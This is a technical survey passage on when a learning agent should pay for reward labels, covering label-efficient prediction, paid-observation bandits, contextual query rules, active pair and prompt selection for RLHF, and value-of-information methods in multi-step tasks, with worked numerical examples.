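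They also describe a "lazy" forecaster that keeps following the same expert until its next label arrives. It changes experts at most once per label, which is useful when switching is disruptive, and it has the same bound on expected regret if the adversary fixes all outcomes in advance. If the cap grows over time, average regret per round can still fall to zero as long as the number of labels grows faster than log T × log log T.

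A label is more useful if it arrives before the agent acts. In *Online Learning with Sublinear Best-Action Queries* (2024), a query reveals the round's best action before the learner chooses, and the learner gets no feedback in other rounds. With ten actions, 10,000 rounds and 4,000 queries, the paper's bound on regret is about 29, compared with 339 for labels that arrive afterwards. An active RL agent can't benefit from this, because it sees a reward only after acting.

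If each label costs c and there is no cap, the agent can choose m itself. Its total loss is at most

cm + T√(2 ln N / m),

which has the same form as the total for stationary arms, with B = √(2 ln N). The best choice is m = (T² ln N / 2c²)^(1/3), and the total is then 3cm, or about 2.4 × (c ln N)^(1/3) × T^(2/3). For ten experts, 10,000 rounds and a label cost of 1, the agent buys about 487 labels and loses at most 1,460 in total. This is the same c^(1/3) T^(2/3) rate as before, but the agent spreads its labels over the whole run.

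### Paying to see any arm

A label often applies to only one action. If a language model drafts ten answers to a question, grading one doesn't grade the other nine. In *Advice-Efficient Prediction with Expert Advice*, Seldin, Bartlett and Crammer (2013) study a player who in each round can consult only M of N experts, such as financial advisers who charge for their advice. The player follows one expert, consults M − 1 others at random, and divides each observed loss by the probability of having consulted that expert.

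Their bound on regret is 2√((N/M) T ln N), where N is the number of advisers, M is the number consulted per round, and T is the number of rounds. With ten advisers and 10,000 rounds, the bound is 960 if the player consults one adviser per round and 679 if it consults two. Consulting a second adviser also makes the loss estimates steadier. If the player consults only the adviser it follows, and follows a particular adviser one time in a thousand, it has to multiply that adviser's observed loss by a thousand. If it also consults one of the other nine at random, it never multiplies a loss by more than nine.

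*Prediction with Limited Advice and Multiarmed Bandits with Paid Observations* replaces this quota with a price. In each round, the agent plays one arm and earns its reward, then chooses any set of arms to observe, at a cost of c each. It can leave out the arm it played. The agent flips a separate coin for each of the k arms, observes that arm with probability r, and divides any observed loss by r. The observations cost ckrT on average, and the argument for label-efficient prediction limits the remaining regret to √(2T ln k / r). Choosing r to minimise the sum gives a total of order

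(ck ln k)^(1/3) T^(2/3).

For ten arms, 10,000 rounds and c = 1, the best r is about 0.0105. The agent then buys about 1,050 observations and loses at most 3,140 in total. That bound is 10^(1/3) (about 2.15) times the one for label-efficient prediction, because each label now reveals the reward of one arm instead of all ten. The paper's full bound has a further term of order √(T ln k), which dominates when c is so small that the agent can observe every arm in every round.

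Any strategy for an active bandit, where the agent can query only the arm it plays, is also allowed when the agent can observe any arm. The lower bound for paid observations therefore also applies to active bandits whose rewards can change arbitrarily. That bound grows as (ck)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors, and includes the dependence on k that the later lower bound by Tucker and colleagues leaves out.

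Having to play an arm in order to observe it makes little difference unless the query cost c is small. Playing an unwanted arm loses at most 1 in reward, so each observation loses at most c + 1 in total. An active bandit agent can pull and query a random arm in a small, randomly chosen share of rounds, and choose arms by exponential weights without querying in the rest. In the example, having to play the observed arm raises the total from 3,140 to about 3,960. The difference is larger when c = 0, because an agent that can observe any arm then observes all of them, and its regret grows as √(T ln k), compared with √(kT) for an active bandit.

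### Buying fewer labels when nothing changes

Querying at a constant rate wastes labels if the world is stable. Best-of-both-worlds algorithms avoid much of this waste while keeping their guarantee against an adversary. *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* (Castro, Hellström and van Erven, 2023) presents one for yes-or-no predictions. Its forecaster always requests enough labels to achieve optimal regret in the worst case, but when one expert is strictly better than the others on average, it needs only about √T labels over T rounds, ignoring other factors. In simulations with 50,000 rounds and 225 experts, its regret was only slightly higher than that of a forecaster that received every label.

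For bandits with paid observations, Tsuchiya and Ito's method also queries less often as it settles on an arm. It observes every arm with the same probability, and a small extra term keeps this probability from falling so fast that a single scaled-up loss could distort the estimates.

Their proof shows how one algorithm can achieve both rates without detecting which kind of world it is in. Let W be the expected number of rounds in which the agent plays an inferior arm. Leaving out smaller terms, the algorithm's regret, including what it pays for labels, is at most about

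(A × W²)^(1/3),

where A is proportional to ck log k × log T if c is at least 1. Since W can't exceed T, regret never grows faster than T^(2/3), apart from a logarithmic factor that a more careful argument removes. If the arms are stationary and the best one leads by at least Δ, regret must also be at least ΔW. Both statements can be true only if W is at most A/Δ³, which limits the regret to A/Δ². Regret therefore grows only as log T. If an adversary alters otherwise stationary rewards by a total of C, the extra regret grows as C^(2/3), up to logarithms.

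Baudry and colleagues extend this to problems where the agent sees some context before acting, such as information about a user, and each arm's expected loss depends linearly on d features of that context. They give two algorithms whose worst-case regret grows as (ckd)^(1/3) T^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors. The first uses a single observation probability for all arms and contexts. In a stable environment its regret grows as log T, but the bound can also grow as 1/μ², where μ is the probability of the rarest context. If that context appears 1% of the time, 1/μ² is 10,000.

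The second algorithm sets a separate probability for each arm and context and avoids this factor, but its regret in a stable world grows as log³ T. Over 10,000 rounds, the two extra log factors multiply the bound by about 85. Both algorithms' guarantees require the agent to know exactly how often each context occurs and require those frequencies to stay fixed, even when an adversary chooses the losses.

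### Stopping for good or continuing to sample

Schur and colleagues' proof that an agent loses nothing by permanently stopping its queries assumes that a query in round 1 gives the same information as one in round 9,000. Suppose arm A has an average reward of 0.8 and arm B an average of 0.2, but they swap after 2,500 of 10,000 rounds. With a query cost of 1, an agent that expects a fixed gap of 0.6 makes about 39 queries, then sticks with A and never queries again. It earns about 3,500, while always choosing B would have earned 6,500.

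An agent that keeps sampling at random, as in the active bandit strategy above, queries about 2.6% of rounds and has an expected regret of at most about 1,550. By round 2,500 it is roughly 1,500 ahead of an agent that always plays B. The evidence for B takes about 2,500 more rounds to catch up, by which time the agent has lost its lead, and after that it mostly plays B. If the arms had never swapped, it would still have requested about 260 labels, nearly seven times as many as the agent that stopped.

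Continuing to sample doesn't guarantee the agent will keep up with every change, because regret compares it with the best single arm over the whole run. If A and B swapped rewards after 5,000 rounds, each would earn 5,000 in total. An agent that played A throughout would have no regret apart from its label costs, although switching arms when the rewards swapped would have earned 8,000.

A hospital comparing two drugs whose effects don't change can eventually stop checking outcomes, but a spam filter should keep checking random messages for as long as it runs, because spammers adapt to it. If the designer doesn't know which case applies, an algorithm like Tsuchiya and Ito's is a reasonable compromise, though they ran no experiments to show how many labels it saves in practice. It also queries less the longer one arm stays ahead, so it may be slow to detect a late change.

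## Which situations are worth asking about?

Most systems that need human oversight handle a different situation each time they act. The situation might be a new message for a moderation system, a new visitor for a website, or a new prompt for a language model. Each of these is a context, and whether a label is worth its cost can depend on the context.

With contexts, the agent no longer makes all its queries first and then stops permanently, because the next round can bring a situation it knows much less about.

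Suppose a system moderates 10,000 messages, 90% in English and 10% in Welsh, and has to learn separately for each language which of two filters works better. With a query cost of 1, the earlier formula (with B = 0.17) gives about 84 labels for English and 19 for Welsh. The system should query every message until about round 93, when it has enough English labels, and then only the Welsh ones until about round 193. If it queried every message until it had 19 Welsh labels, it would collect 193 labels, 90 more than it needs.

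If no two situations are identical, the agent can't learn about each one separately. It needs a way to apply a label from one situation to similar ones.

### Delta Max Regret

The Delta Max Regret rule queries when one more label would lower an upper bound on the agent's remaining regret by more than c. For problems with contexts, Tucker and colleagues combine it with LinUCB, an optimistic algorithm that represents each action by a list x of d numbers, called features. LinUCB assumes that an action's average reward is a weighted sum of its features and learns the weights from labels.

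The algorithm keeps track of its labels in a d × d matrix,

V = (σ²/W²) × I + the sum of xxᵀ over all labelled actions,

where σ² is the variance of the noise, W is an upper limit on the size of the weights, and I is the identity matrix. Its uncertainty about an action with features x is

width(x) = √(β xᵀV⁻¹x),

where β depends on the confidence level and grows slowly over time. The width is large if the agent has few labels for similar actions. LinUCB takes the action with the highest sum of estimated reward and width, and with high probability it loses at most twice that action's width in the round.

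Since the agent doesn't know which contexts will come next, the rule uses the largest width that any action could have. If no feature list has a length above 1, this is √(β/λ), where λ is the smallest eigenvalue of V. Roughly speaking, λ counts the labels in the direction the agent has explored least. With T − t rounds left, the agent queries if

(T − t) × (largest width now − largest width after the label) > c.

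The agent can work out both widths in advance, because they depend on which actions it has labelled and not on the rewards it saw.

The value of a label depends on the features of the action the agent is about to take. For example, suppose there are two features, V is diagonal with entries 100 and 25, β stays at 4, and 1,000 rounds remain. The agent has about four times as much evidence on the first feature as on the second, and the largest width is √(4/25) = 0.4.

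| Features of the action | λ after the label | Largest width after the label | Drop over 1,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 25 | 0.4 | 0 |
| (0.6, 0.8) | 25.64 | 0.3950 | 5.0 |
| (0, 1) | 26 | 0.3922 | 7.8 |

With a query cost of 6, the agent queries only the last of these actions. After five such labels, the drop falls just below 6 and the agent stops querying that action too. It never queries the first action while the second feature is the less explored one, however many rounds are left.

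The rule can fail at the start, when V is a multiple of the identity matrix and the agent is equally uncertain in every direction. Like a myopic agent's calculation, it counts the benefit of only one label at a time. With two or more features, a single label reduces the uncertainty in only one direction, so the largest width doesn't fall and the agent never makes its first query. A designer can avoid this by having the agent query in the first few rounds regardless of the rule.

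In simulations with five features, five arms and 10,000 rounds, Tucker and colleagues compared the contextual rule, Delta Max Regret, with Fixed-N and with LinUCB querying every round. Both Delta Max Regret and Fixed-N queried more often when rewards were noisier. But Delta Max Regret still didn't query every round when the noise had a standard deviation of about 3.2 and average rewards lay between −1 and 1. On the Yahoo data, the agent chose among 20 articles for each visitor, using 35 features of the visitor and the article. Over 1,000 rounds, with query costs of 0.01 and 0.1, the agent did as well as a regression model trained on all the data without query costs. Tucker and colleagues don't prove a regret bound for the contextual rule.

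### Confidence-Budget Matching

An agent with a label budget has to decide whether to save labels for later contexts. In the simplest, greedy approach, the agent queries whenever the budget allows and otherwise follows a randomly chosen earlier policy. Efroni and colleagues prove that this works well if the contexts arrive at random and the budget follows a schedule set in advance.

Suppose there are two contexts with two arms each, and in each context one arm always gives a reward of 1 and the other always gives 0. In each of 10,000 rounds, the budget grows by one label with probability 1/2, so the agent gets about 5,000 labels. If the contexts are also random, it uses about 2,500 labels in each, far more than it needs to find the better arms.

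Now suppose an adversary presents the first context whenever a new label becomes available and the second context in all other rounds. The greedy agent immediately uses every label on the first context. In the 5,000 rounds with the second context, it has no labels and no information, so it picks the wrong arm half the time. Its regret is about 2,500, or T/4, which matches the lower bound that Efroni and colleagues prove for greedy agents. This could also happen without an adversary. If reviewers work only during the day, a greedy system may use all their time on daytime messages and learn nothing about those that arrive at night.

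Confidence-Budget Matching avoids this by querying only if

width of the confidence interval for the chosen action ≥ α/√B(t),

where B(t) is the total budget released so far. The threshold falls as the budget grows. In a bandit with k arms and no contexts, α is proportional to √k, apart from logarithms. An arm with n labels has an interval whose width is proportional to 1/√n, so the rule roughly amounts to querying an arm if it has fewer than B(t)/k labels.

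The example has four combinations of context and arm, so each can have a quarter of the budget. After 1,000 rounds, B(t) is about 500, so each combination's share is about 125. The agent stops querying an arm in the first context once it has that many labels for the arm there, which leaves about 250 labels for the second context. Efroni and colleagues prove that the agent never exceeds its budget. They also prove that when the budget grows in proportion to time, as here, regret grows as √T, apart from logarithmic factors, even if an adversary controls both the contexts and the budget.

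This protection can leave labels unused. If the second context appears in only 100 of the 10,000 rounds, the agent still reserves about 2,500 labels for it but can use at most 100. The agent also doesn't check whether a label could change its choice. It keeps querying an arm until the arm's share runs out, even if that arm is clearly the best. This does no harm under a fixed budget, but it would be wasteful if each label carried a penalty.

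### Asking when experts disagree

A forecaster that follows expert advice can use disagreement among the experts to find useful labels. If every expert predicts that a message is spam, the label will count for or against all of them equally, so it can't help the forecaster choose between them.

The forecaster in *Adaptive Selective Sampling for Online Prediction with Experts* calculates A, the share of the total weight held by experts that predict 1, and queries with probability

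q = min(4A(1 − A) + η/3, 1),

where η is the learning rate. It then applies importance weighting, dividing any observed loss by q. With ten experts and 10,000 rounds, the best η is about 0.043. The forecaster always queries if the weight is split evenly, queries 37% of the time if it is split 90/10, and queries 5% of the time if it is split 99/1. Its expected regret still meets the full-feedback bound of 107. The formula for q comes from working backwards from this bound to find roughly the lowest probability that preserves it.

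How many labels this saves depends on how quickly the weights settle on one expert. In the paper's simulations, with 225 experts and 50,000 rounds, η/3 was about 0.01, so a forecaster that had almost fully settled would request about 500 labels over a run of that length. Each expert predicted 1 whenever a random number between 0 and 1 was above its own threshold, and the best threshold was 0.5. The outcomes were noisy, and even the best expert was wrong 37.5% of the time in one test and about 26% in another. The forecaster requested far fewer than 50,000 labels in both tests, and fewer in the less noisy one. The proven limit on the number of labels is much looser. It exceeds 50,000 for a gap of 0.2 between the best expert and the rest, so it doesn't guarantee any saving in a run of this length.

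### Prompts as contexts

Training a language model on human judgements is also a contextual problem. The prompt is the context, the response is the action, and a person's judgement is the label. Usually the person picks the better of two responses, so the designer can choose which responses to compare as well as which prompts to ask about. Unlike in active RL, the quality of the responses during training usually doesn't matter, only that of the final model. The designer also tends to have a label budget instead of a price per query. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) therefore treats the choice of labels as experimental design.

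Early results were mixed. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (2022) used disagreement among several reward models, which predict human judgements, to choose pairs of summaries for people to compare. It found no significant improvement over choosing pairs without using the disagreement. *CoAct* (2026) describes two rules that Muldrew and colleagues proposed in 2024. One chooses the prompts for which the model's output is least predictable, as measured by entropy, and the other chooses the pairs of responses for which the predicted preference is closest to a tie. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier active exploration methods reduced the number of labels needed by a factor of two to five.

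### Which responses to compare

Asghari and colleagues report a larger gain. They trained a nine-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma model. For each prompt, the model writes 16 responses, and an ensemble of 100 small networks predicts which response in each pair a person would prefer. The algorithm then queries the pair on which the predictions vary most. In one example, the prompt asks whether a comment about drinking water is positive or negative. Comparing "Positive." with "Positive sentiment." would be almost useless, so the algorithm picks "positive" and "Neutral" instead.

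With fewer than 20,000 labels, this model matched one trained on 200,000 labels by the standard method, which collects all the labels before training starts. This gain of more than ten times comes partly from choosing better pairs and partly from updating the model as labels arrive. A version that updated in the same way but compared random pairs also beat the standard method, though by less. The labels came from a simulator, a larger model trained on real human feedback. Asghari and colleagues also project a gain of 1,000 times at a million labels, but this extends a fitted curve far beyond their data.

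In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) separate the choice of pairs from the training method. They collected responses to about 60,000 prompts from 30 models, used different rules to choose one pair of responses per prompt, and had a language model judge the pairs. They then trained the same eight-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on each rule's labels. The table shows how much its average score on four benchmarks improved from a base of 0.506, and how much the score of a reward model trained on the same labels improved from a base of 0.290.

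| Rule | Pair it chooses | Gain of trained model | Gain of reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Any two responses | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| InfoMax | The most uncertain comparison | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | Two responses that may be the best | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | One that may be the best and one that may be the worst | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | The largest plausible difference in quality | 0.120 | 0.339 |
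| DeltaQwen | Responses from one small and one large model, with no judge | 0.137 | 0.100 |

Choosing the most uncertain comparison gave a worse model than choosing at random. Double Thompson sampling, which is designed to keep regret low, also did worse, because it often compared two strong responses and the model learned little from the difference. The two rules designed to pick pairs with a large difference in quality did much better. A model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs beat one trained on 60,000 random pairs.

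Tracking uncertainty may not explain much of this gain. DeltaQwen, which uses no uncertainty estimates or labels, produced the best trained model by always treating the larger model's response as the better one. But it did badly on the reward model and lost much of its advantage under two other training methods.

### Which prompts to label

Correct answers to some prompts are expensive to obtain. In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on mathematics problems with correct answers for only 20% of them. Most of the rules they compared used the model's most common answer as a substitute label for the remaining problems. The table shows average percentage scores on six mathematics benchmarks.

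| Problems with correct answers | 1.7 billion parameters | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 23.2 | 32.0 | 36.5 |
| Random 20% | 22.9 | 32.2 | 35.5 |
| 20% chosen by entropy | 22.5 | 31.5 | 36.9 |
| 20% chosen by response probability | 22.2 | 32.7 | 36.2 |
| 20% chosen by CARE | 25.7 | 37.1 | 43.6 |
| All | 26.7 | 41.1 | 44.6 |

The two uncertainty rules did about as well as random choice, and none of the three was clearly better than using no correct answers. When the model's most common answer is wrong, training on it makes the model more confident in that answer. A rule that queries only the problems where the model seems unsure therefore doesn't correct these errors.

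CARE, the method Wang and colleagues propose, instead predicts how much the correct answer would change the training signal. Suppose five of the model's eight attempts at a problem give the answer 12 and three give 15. Majority voting rewards the attempts that gave 12. If the correct answer is 15, the label reverses the signal for every attempt, which is the largest possible change. If neither answer is correct, the label removes the signal, and the change is half as large. If the eight attempts had all given the same wrong answer, the label would change nothing, because this training method learns only from differences between attempts.

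CARE learns to make these predictions from the labels it has already obtained. It keeps the majority answer where that answer looks reliable, queries the problems where it predicts a large change, and discards the rest. Discarding problems accounts for part of the gain, since the other rules also did better when they trained only on their labelled problems. The choice of queries also helps, since CARE scored lower when its queries were picked at random from the same doubtful problems.

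*Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (2025) describes how Google selects advertisements for human experts to label for moderation. A language model first classifies the advertisements, clustering finds where its positive and negative classifications overlap, and experts label those confusing cases. The model then trains on these labels, and the process repeats. With a model of 3.25 billion parameters, 250 to 450 expert labels did at least as well as about 100,000 labels from crowd workers. This is roughly 220 to 400 times fewer labels, well short of the 10,000 in the title. Experts also replaced crowd workers, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from choosing better cases.

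### When random choice does as well

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) tested an active rule on four models with 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, using 10,000 examples per task. The rule picks the prompts with the highest entropy, then the response pairs with the largest difference in the model's own implied preference. Several automated judges, including GPT-5 models, supplied the labels.

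The active rule did not consistently improve on random choice in how often the judges preferred the trained model to the original. It did worse than random choice when GPT-5-mini judged the smallest model. Each cycle of querying and training also took about 20 times as long.

The active rule did help when training was unstable. When Oh and colleagues trained the two-billion-parameter Gemma model to avoid harmful responses, random choice lowered its scores on general benchmarks by an average of 9.6 percentage points with one judge and 12.4 with another. These averages reflect a few runs in which the model's abilities collapsed. With the active rule, the scores hardly changed.

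Oh and colleagues suggest that a capable model's responses are so varied and relevant that a random sample contains most of what the model needs to learn. *ActiveDPO* (2025) similarly reports that different selection methods perform more alike on larger models, and on very noisy data. The pool of responses may matter too. Melikidze and colleagues used responses from 30 models of very different quality, which gave their rules a wider range to choose from. Oh and colleagues tested only one active rule and no model above seven billion parameters, so their results do not show whether other rules would help on much larger models.

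### Why poor uncertainty estimates undermine the rules

Delta Max Regret and Confidence-Budget Matching depend on confidence intervals that shrink at a known rate as labels arrive. This works when rewards are a weighted sum of known features, but that rate is not guaranteed for a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that researchers have not fully studied how good the usual approximations are for deep networks.

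A rule that chooses queries using only an ensemble's average prediction can't separate ignorance from noise. Suppose the average is a 50% chance that a person prefers the first of two responses. If every network predicts 50%, people probably disagree about the pair, and another label won't resolve the disagreement. If half the networks predict 10% and half predict 90%, a label would indicate which half is closer to the truth.

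Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, try to measure only the uncertainty that comes from the reward model's ignorance. Their estimate has nearly the same form as LinUCB's confidence width, so it is large for pairs of responses unlike those in the training data. The reward model judges the familiar pairs, and the unfamiliar ones go to a language model that reasons before answering but costs more to run. For the same number of calls to the language model, choosing pairs this way gave more accurate judgements and produced better models after training than choosing them at random.

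Even an estimate of the right quantity may be too inaccurate to help. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* found only a weak correlation between its ensemble's estimates and the true uncertainty, which probably explains why its active learning failed. Suppose a designer labels the 20% of prompts with the highest uncertainty scores, and both the scores and the true values of the labels follow normal distributions. The chosen labels would be worth 1.4 standard deviations more than average if the scores were perfect, but only 0.14 more if the correlation between scores and true values were 0.1, which is hard to distinguish from random choice.

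Errors in the estimates can also persist. If all the networks in an ensemble share the same mistake, they agree, so the agent doesn't query and never gets the label that would correct them. Making some queries at random reduces this risk. The selective-sampling forecaster does this to some extent, since it still queries about 5% of the time when 99% of the weight is on one answer.

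## In a task with many steps, which rewards matter?

In a task with many steps, unlike in a contextual problem, the agent's action affects which situation it faces next, and therefore which rewards it can collect later. The agent receives some rewards whatever it does, and it gains nothing by observing them.

### Two forks

Schulze and Evans use two small environments to show the difference. In Late Fork, the agent walks down a corridor in which each state offers only one action, then chooses between two actions at the end. In Early Fork, it makes its only choice at the start, and each option leads down a separate corridor. The agent knows the layout of both environments but none of the rewards.

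Suppose each episode lasts three steps, there are 20 episodes, and querying a reward costs 0.5. In the Late Fork environment, the two corridor steps give rewards of 0.3 and 0.1, and the last step gives 0.2 on the left or 0.6 on the right. In the Early Fork environment, the left branch gives 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, and the right branch gives 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. In both, going left earns 0.6 per episode and going right earns 1. The rewards have no noise, so querying a reward once reveals it exactly. The table shows the total return over the 20 episodes, after query costs.

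| What the agent queries | Late Fork | Early Fork |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (it chooses at random) | 16.0 | 16.0 |
| Both actions at the fork, once each | 18.6 | 11.4 |
| Every action, once each | 17.6 | 16.6 |

In Late Fork, the two corridor labels cost 1.0 and don't help the agent choose. If the first corridor reward were 30 instead of 0.3, both paths would earn 29.7 more and the right one would still be better by 0.4. In Early Fork, the first reward on the left is higher than the first on the right, so an agent that observes only those two rewards chooses the worse branch. It needs all six rewards to compare the two totals.

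The expected return of a policy π is the sum of d_π(s,a) × R(s,a) over all states and actions, where d_π(s,a) is the average number of times per episode that π takes action a in state s. Two policies π and π′ therefore differ in return by

Σ [d_π(s,a) − d_π′(s,a)] × R(s,a).

If every policy takes a state-action equally often, the term for that state-action is zero, so its reward doesn't affect which policy is best. Krueger and colleagues call such state-actions unavoidable, and give the example of the starting board in chess, which appears exactly once in every game. Their test environment, the long-Y, has a long stem that splits in two at the end, and only the two end states are worth querying.

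An unavoidable reward can still be worth querying if it reveals something about other rewards. If the corridor and one of the branches are both muddy, the agent can query the reward in the corridor to learn how bad mud is before it chooses a branch.

### Mapping before buying

To recognise an unavoidable step, the agent has to know where its actions lead, which it can learn without querying rewards. Krueger and colleagues point out that it is therefore sometimes best to learn the dynamics first and query rewards only afterwards.

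Suppose a Late Fork corridor has eight rooms, each with its own reward and two doors, and the agent doesn't know that both doors lead to the same next room. Querying once in each room would cost 4.0. If the agent instead spends two episodes without querying, trying both doors of every room and both ends of the fork, it loses only 0.4 in reward and learns that it doesn't need to query in the corridor.

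*Provably Feedback-Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Active Reward Learning* (Kong and Yang, 2023) builds a full method on this order. The agent first explores without rewards. It then picks the stored steps that would be most informative about the reward function and asks a person whether each action was good or bad. Apart from logarithmic factors, the number of questions is at most proportional to episode length times the square of the reward function's complexity. It doesn't depend on how complicated the dynamics are or how close to optimal the final policy has to be.

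This result requires the person's answers to be clearly better than chance for every action. The number of questions grows with the inverse square of the person's margin above 50%, so someone who is right 60% of the time has to answer nine times as many as someone who is right 80% of the time. In a small simulation, the agent needed about 150 answers and 2,000 steps in the environment to get within 0.01 of the best return. To get within 0.02, it needed about 70 answers, while an agent that didn't choose its questions needed about 200.

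Mapping saves queries but can take a great deal of time. Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, prove that an agent that must be ready for any reward function needs, in the worst case, on the order of

τ³S²A/ε²

episodes, where τ is the number of steps per episode, S and A are the numbers of states and actions, and ε is the permitted loss in return. With ten steps, ten states, two actions and a permitted loss of 0.2, this is 5 million episodes, leaving out constants. If the agent knows that the reward function comes from a limited set, the number falls by a factor of about S, to 500,000. Ridel and Cohen also don't count the rewards their agent misses while exploring. An active RL agent does lose those rewards, so it should map only the parts of the environment that could affect its choice.

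### The value of a sample and of certainty

Once the agent knows the layout, it has to put a value on each label. Decision theory has two measures for this. The expected value of perfect information (EVPI) is the average gain from learning a quantity exactly before acting. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the average gain from a limited number of noisy observations of it, and never exceeds the EVPI.

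For example, suppose the left end of a fork is known to be worth 0.4 on average. The right end gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and the agent thinks these equally likely. Without more information it goes right, which is worth 0.5 on average. If it knew the right end's true average, it would go left half the time and earn 0.2 more when it did, so the EVPI is 0.1 per episode. A single label showing a reward of 0 would lower the agent's estimate of the right end to 0.32, so it would switch to the left and gain 0.08. The agent would see a 0 half the time, so the EVSI of one label is 0.04 per episode.

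Over 20 further episodes, the label is worth 0.8 (the total EVSI) and certainty is worth 2 (the total EVPI). An optimal agent queries when the total EVSI exceeds the query cost, c. If c is 1, this agent shouldn't query for a single label, although an agent that used the EVPI would. As with bandits, several labels together may still justify their combined query cost.

### Choosing how often to query each action

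Krueger and colleagues base their methods on posterior sampling, a form of Thompson sampling for tasks with many steps. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one possible environment from its posterior and follows the best policy for it until the episode ends. On its own this method never queries the reward, so the agent needs a separate rule for when to do so.

The simplest rule is First-N, which queries the reward for each state-action pair the first N times the agent takes it. The designer has to choose N, and the rule queries unavoidable steps as often as any others. In a long-Y with eight states in the stem and two at the ends, First-N with N = 25 makes 250 queries, of which 200 are wasted on the stem.

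Simulated Query Rollout (SQR) chooses N by simulation:

1. The agent draws several possible environments from its posterior.
2. For each candidate value of N, it simulates its own behaviour in those environments over all the episodes, including what it would learn from the labels.
3. It adopts the N with the highest average return after query costs.

Each candidate value of N requires a complete simulated run in every sampled environment, so the agent can compare only a few. An approximate version, ASQR, assumes that the simulated agent learns the queried rewards directly, without first reaching the states. The agent can also repeat ASQR before every episode to adjust N to the time left. However, both versions use the same N everywhere, including in the stem of the long-Y.

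The value-of-information methods give each state-action its own number of queries. They compare an informed agent, which knows the reward R(s,a), with an ignorant one, which doesn't:

VOI = average over possible environments M of [V_M(π_informed) − V_M(π_ignorant)],

where V_M(π) is the return per episode of policy π in environment M. The agent then sets

N(s,a) = k × E × VOI / c.

E is the number of episodes left, and k sets how readily the agent queries, not the number of arms. On an unavoidable step, the informed and ignorant agents follow the same policy, so the value of information (VOI) is zero and the agent never queries.

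"Greedy" VOI assumes that the informed agent has the present agent's beliefs and also knows the one reward in question. "Omniscient" VOI assumes that both agents already know every other reward. The two can disagree when rewards matter only in combination. Suppose the right branch of an Early Fork is known to be worth 1, while the left has two unknown rewards, each equally likely to be 0 or 0.6. Learning that one of them is 0.6 raises the left branch's expected total only to 0.9, so the agent still goes right, and the greedy VOI of each reward is zero. If the agent already knew that the other reward was 0.6, this one would determine which branch is better, so the omniscient VOI of each is 0.05. But learning both rewards is worth 0.05 in total, so the omniscient method counts the same benefit twice.

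Both versions measure the value of perfect information, so the formula allows more queries than are worthwhile. In the earlier example, the VOI is 0.1. With 1,000 episodes left, c = 1 and k = 1, the agent may request 100 labels, which would cost as much as the information is worth. About a dozen would nearly always be enough to tell an average of 0.2 from one of 0.8. The formula also leaves out the reward an agent loses by taking a detour to query a state.

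### When it paid not to ask

Krueger and colleagues tested these methods on the long-Y, on a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the far end, and on a 4×4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along its diagonal. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a query cost of 1 or 10. They compared the methods with an agent that never queried and with two baselines. One baseline could query each state-action pair up to 25 times, and the other could make the same total number of queries with no limit per pair.

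The value-of-information methods did better in the long-Y because they didn't query the stem. The methods based on ASQR did better in the chain and the grid, where the value-of-information agents collected more reward, but their extra query costs exceeded the gain. This overspending is consistent with the formula being generous at k = 1, the value used in the tests. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a smaller k might help.

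These agents also requested too few of their labels early on. To save time, each agent estimated the VOI from a single sampled environment. In the fork example, knowing the right end's average helps only if that average is 0.2, so a query would appear to have no benefit in half of all samples.

Never querying did remarkably well in the chain when each query cost 10. Krueger and colleagues think this was because the task was difficult and the agent's prior was too optimistic about the rewards. The total cost of querying probably mattered too. If the chain has two actions in each of ten states, querying every action in every state 25 times costs 5,000, whereas an agent that collected a reward of 1 in every episode would earn only 4,096. Krueger and colleagues describe the experiments as limited and not a rigorous test of the methods.

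### Asking what separates the best policies

Valuing each reward separately is a weak approach because the best policy often depends on a combination of rewards. In *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021) compare whole policies instead. In their example, a robot has four steps to collect food for a person whose tastes it doesn't know. The map contains a cherry, a pear, an apple and some corn, and only two routes could be best. Both pick up the cherry and neither reaches the pear, so the robot needs to ask only about the apple and the corn. A method that tries to learn the whole reward function would ask about all four.

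Information Directed Reward Learning (IDRL) finds such questions in a larger task as follows. The agent draws several reward functions from its posterior and computes a good policy for each, which gives it a set of policies that might be best. From these it picks the pair whose difference in return is most uncertain:

(π₁, π₂) = the pair with the largest H(G(π) − G(π′)),

where G is a policy's return and H is entropy. It then asks the question whose answer should tell it most about that difference:

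q* = the question with the largest I(G(π₁) − G(π₂); answer to q),

where I is the expected information gain. Unlike information-directed sampling, IDRL doesn't weigh this information against the regret of collecting it.

Lindner and colleagues considered asking directly which policy is best, but this would require a probability for every possible policy. It would also waste questions on policies with nearly equal returns, where a wrong choice hardly matters.

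If the agent's beliefs about the rewards are normal and independent, the second step has a simple form. One label for a state reduces the variance of the difference in return by

w² × v²/(v + σ²),

where v is the variance of the agent's belief about that reward, σ² is the noise in the label, and w is how many more times per episode one policy visits the state than the other. For the cherry, w is zero, so its label is worthless however uncertain the agent is about it. A state that one policy visits in 95% of episodes and the other in 90% has a w of 0.05, so its label is worth 1/400 as much as one for an equally uncertain state that only one policy visits.

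Lindner and colleagues tested IDRL on simulated robots that had to move along a corridor and stop at a goal. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. The table shows the regret of the final policy after 20 ratings.

| Method | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|
| Random clips | 11.8 | 15 |
| Clips most informative about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
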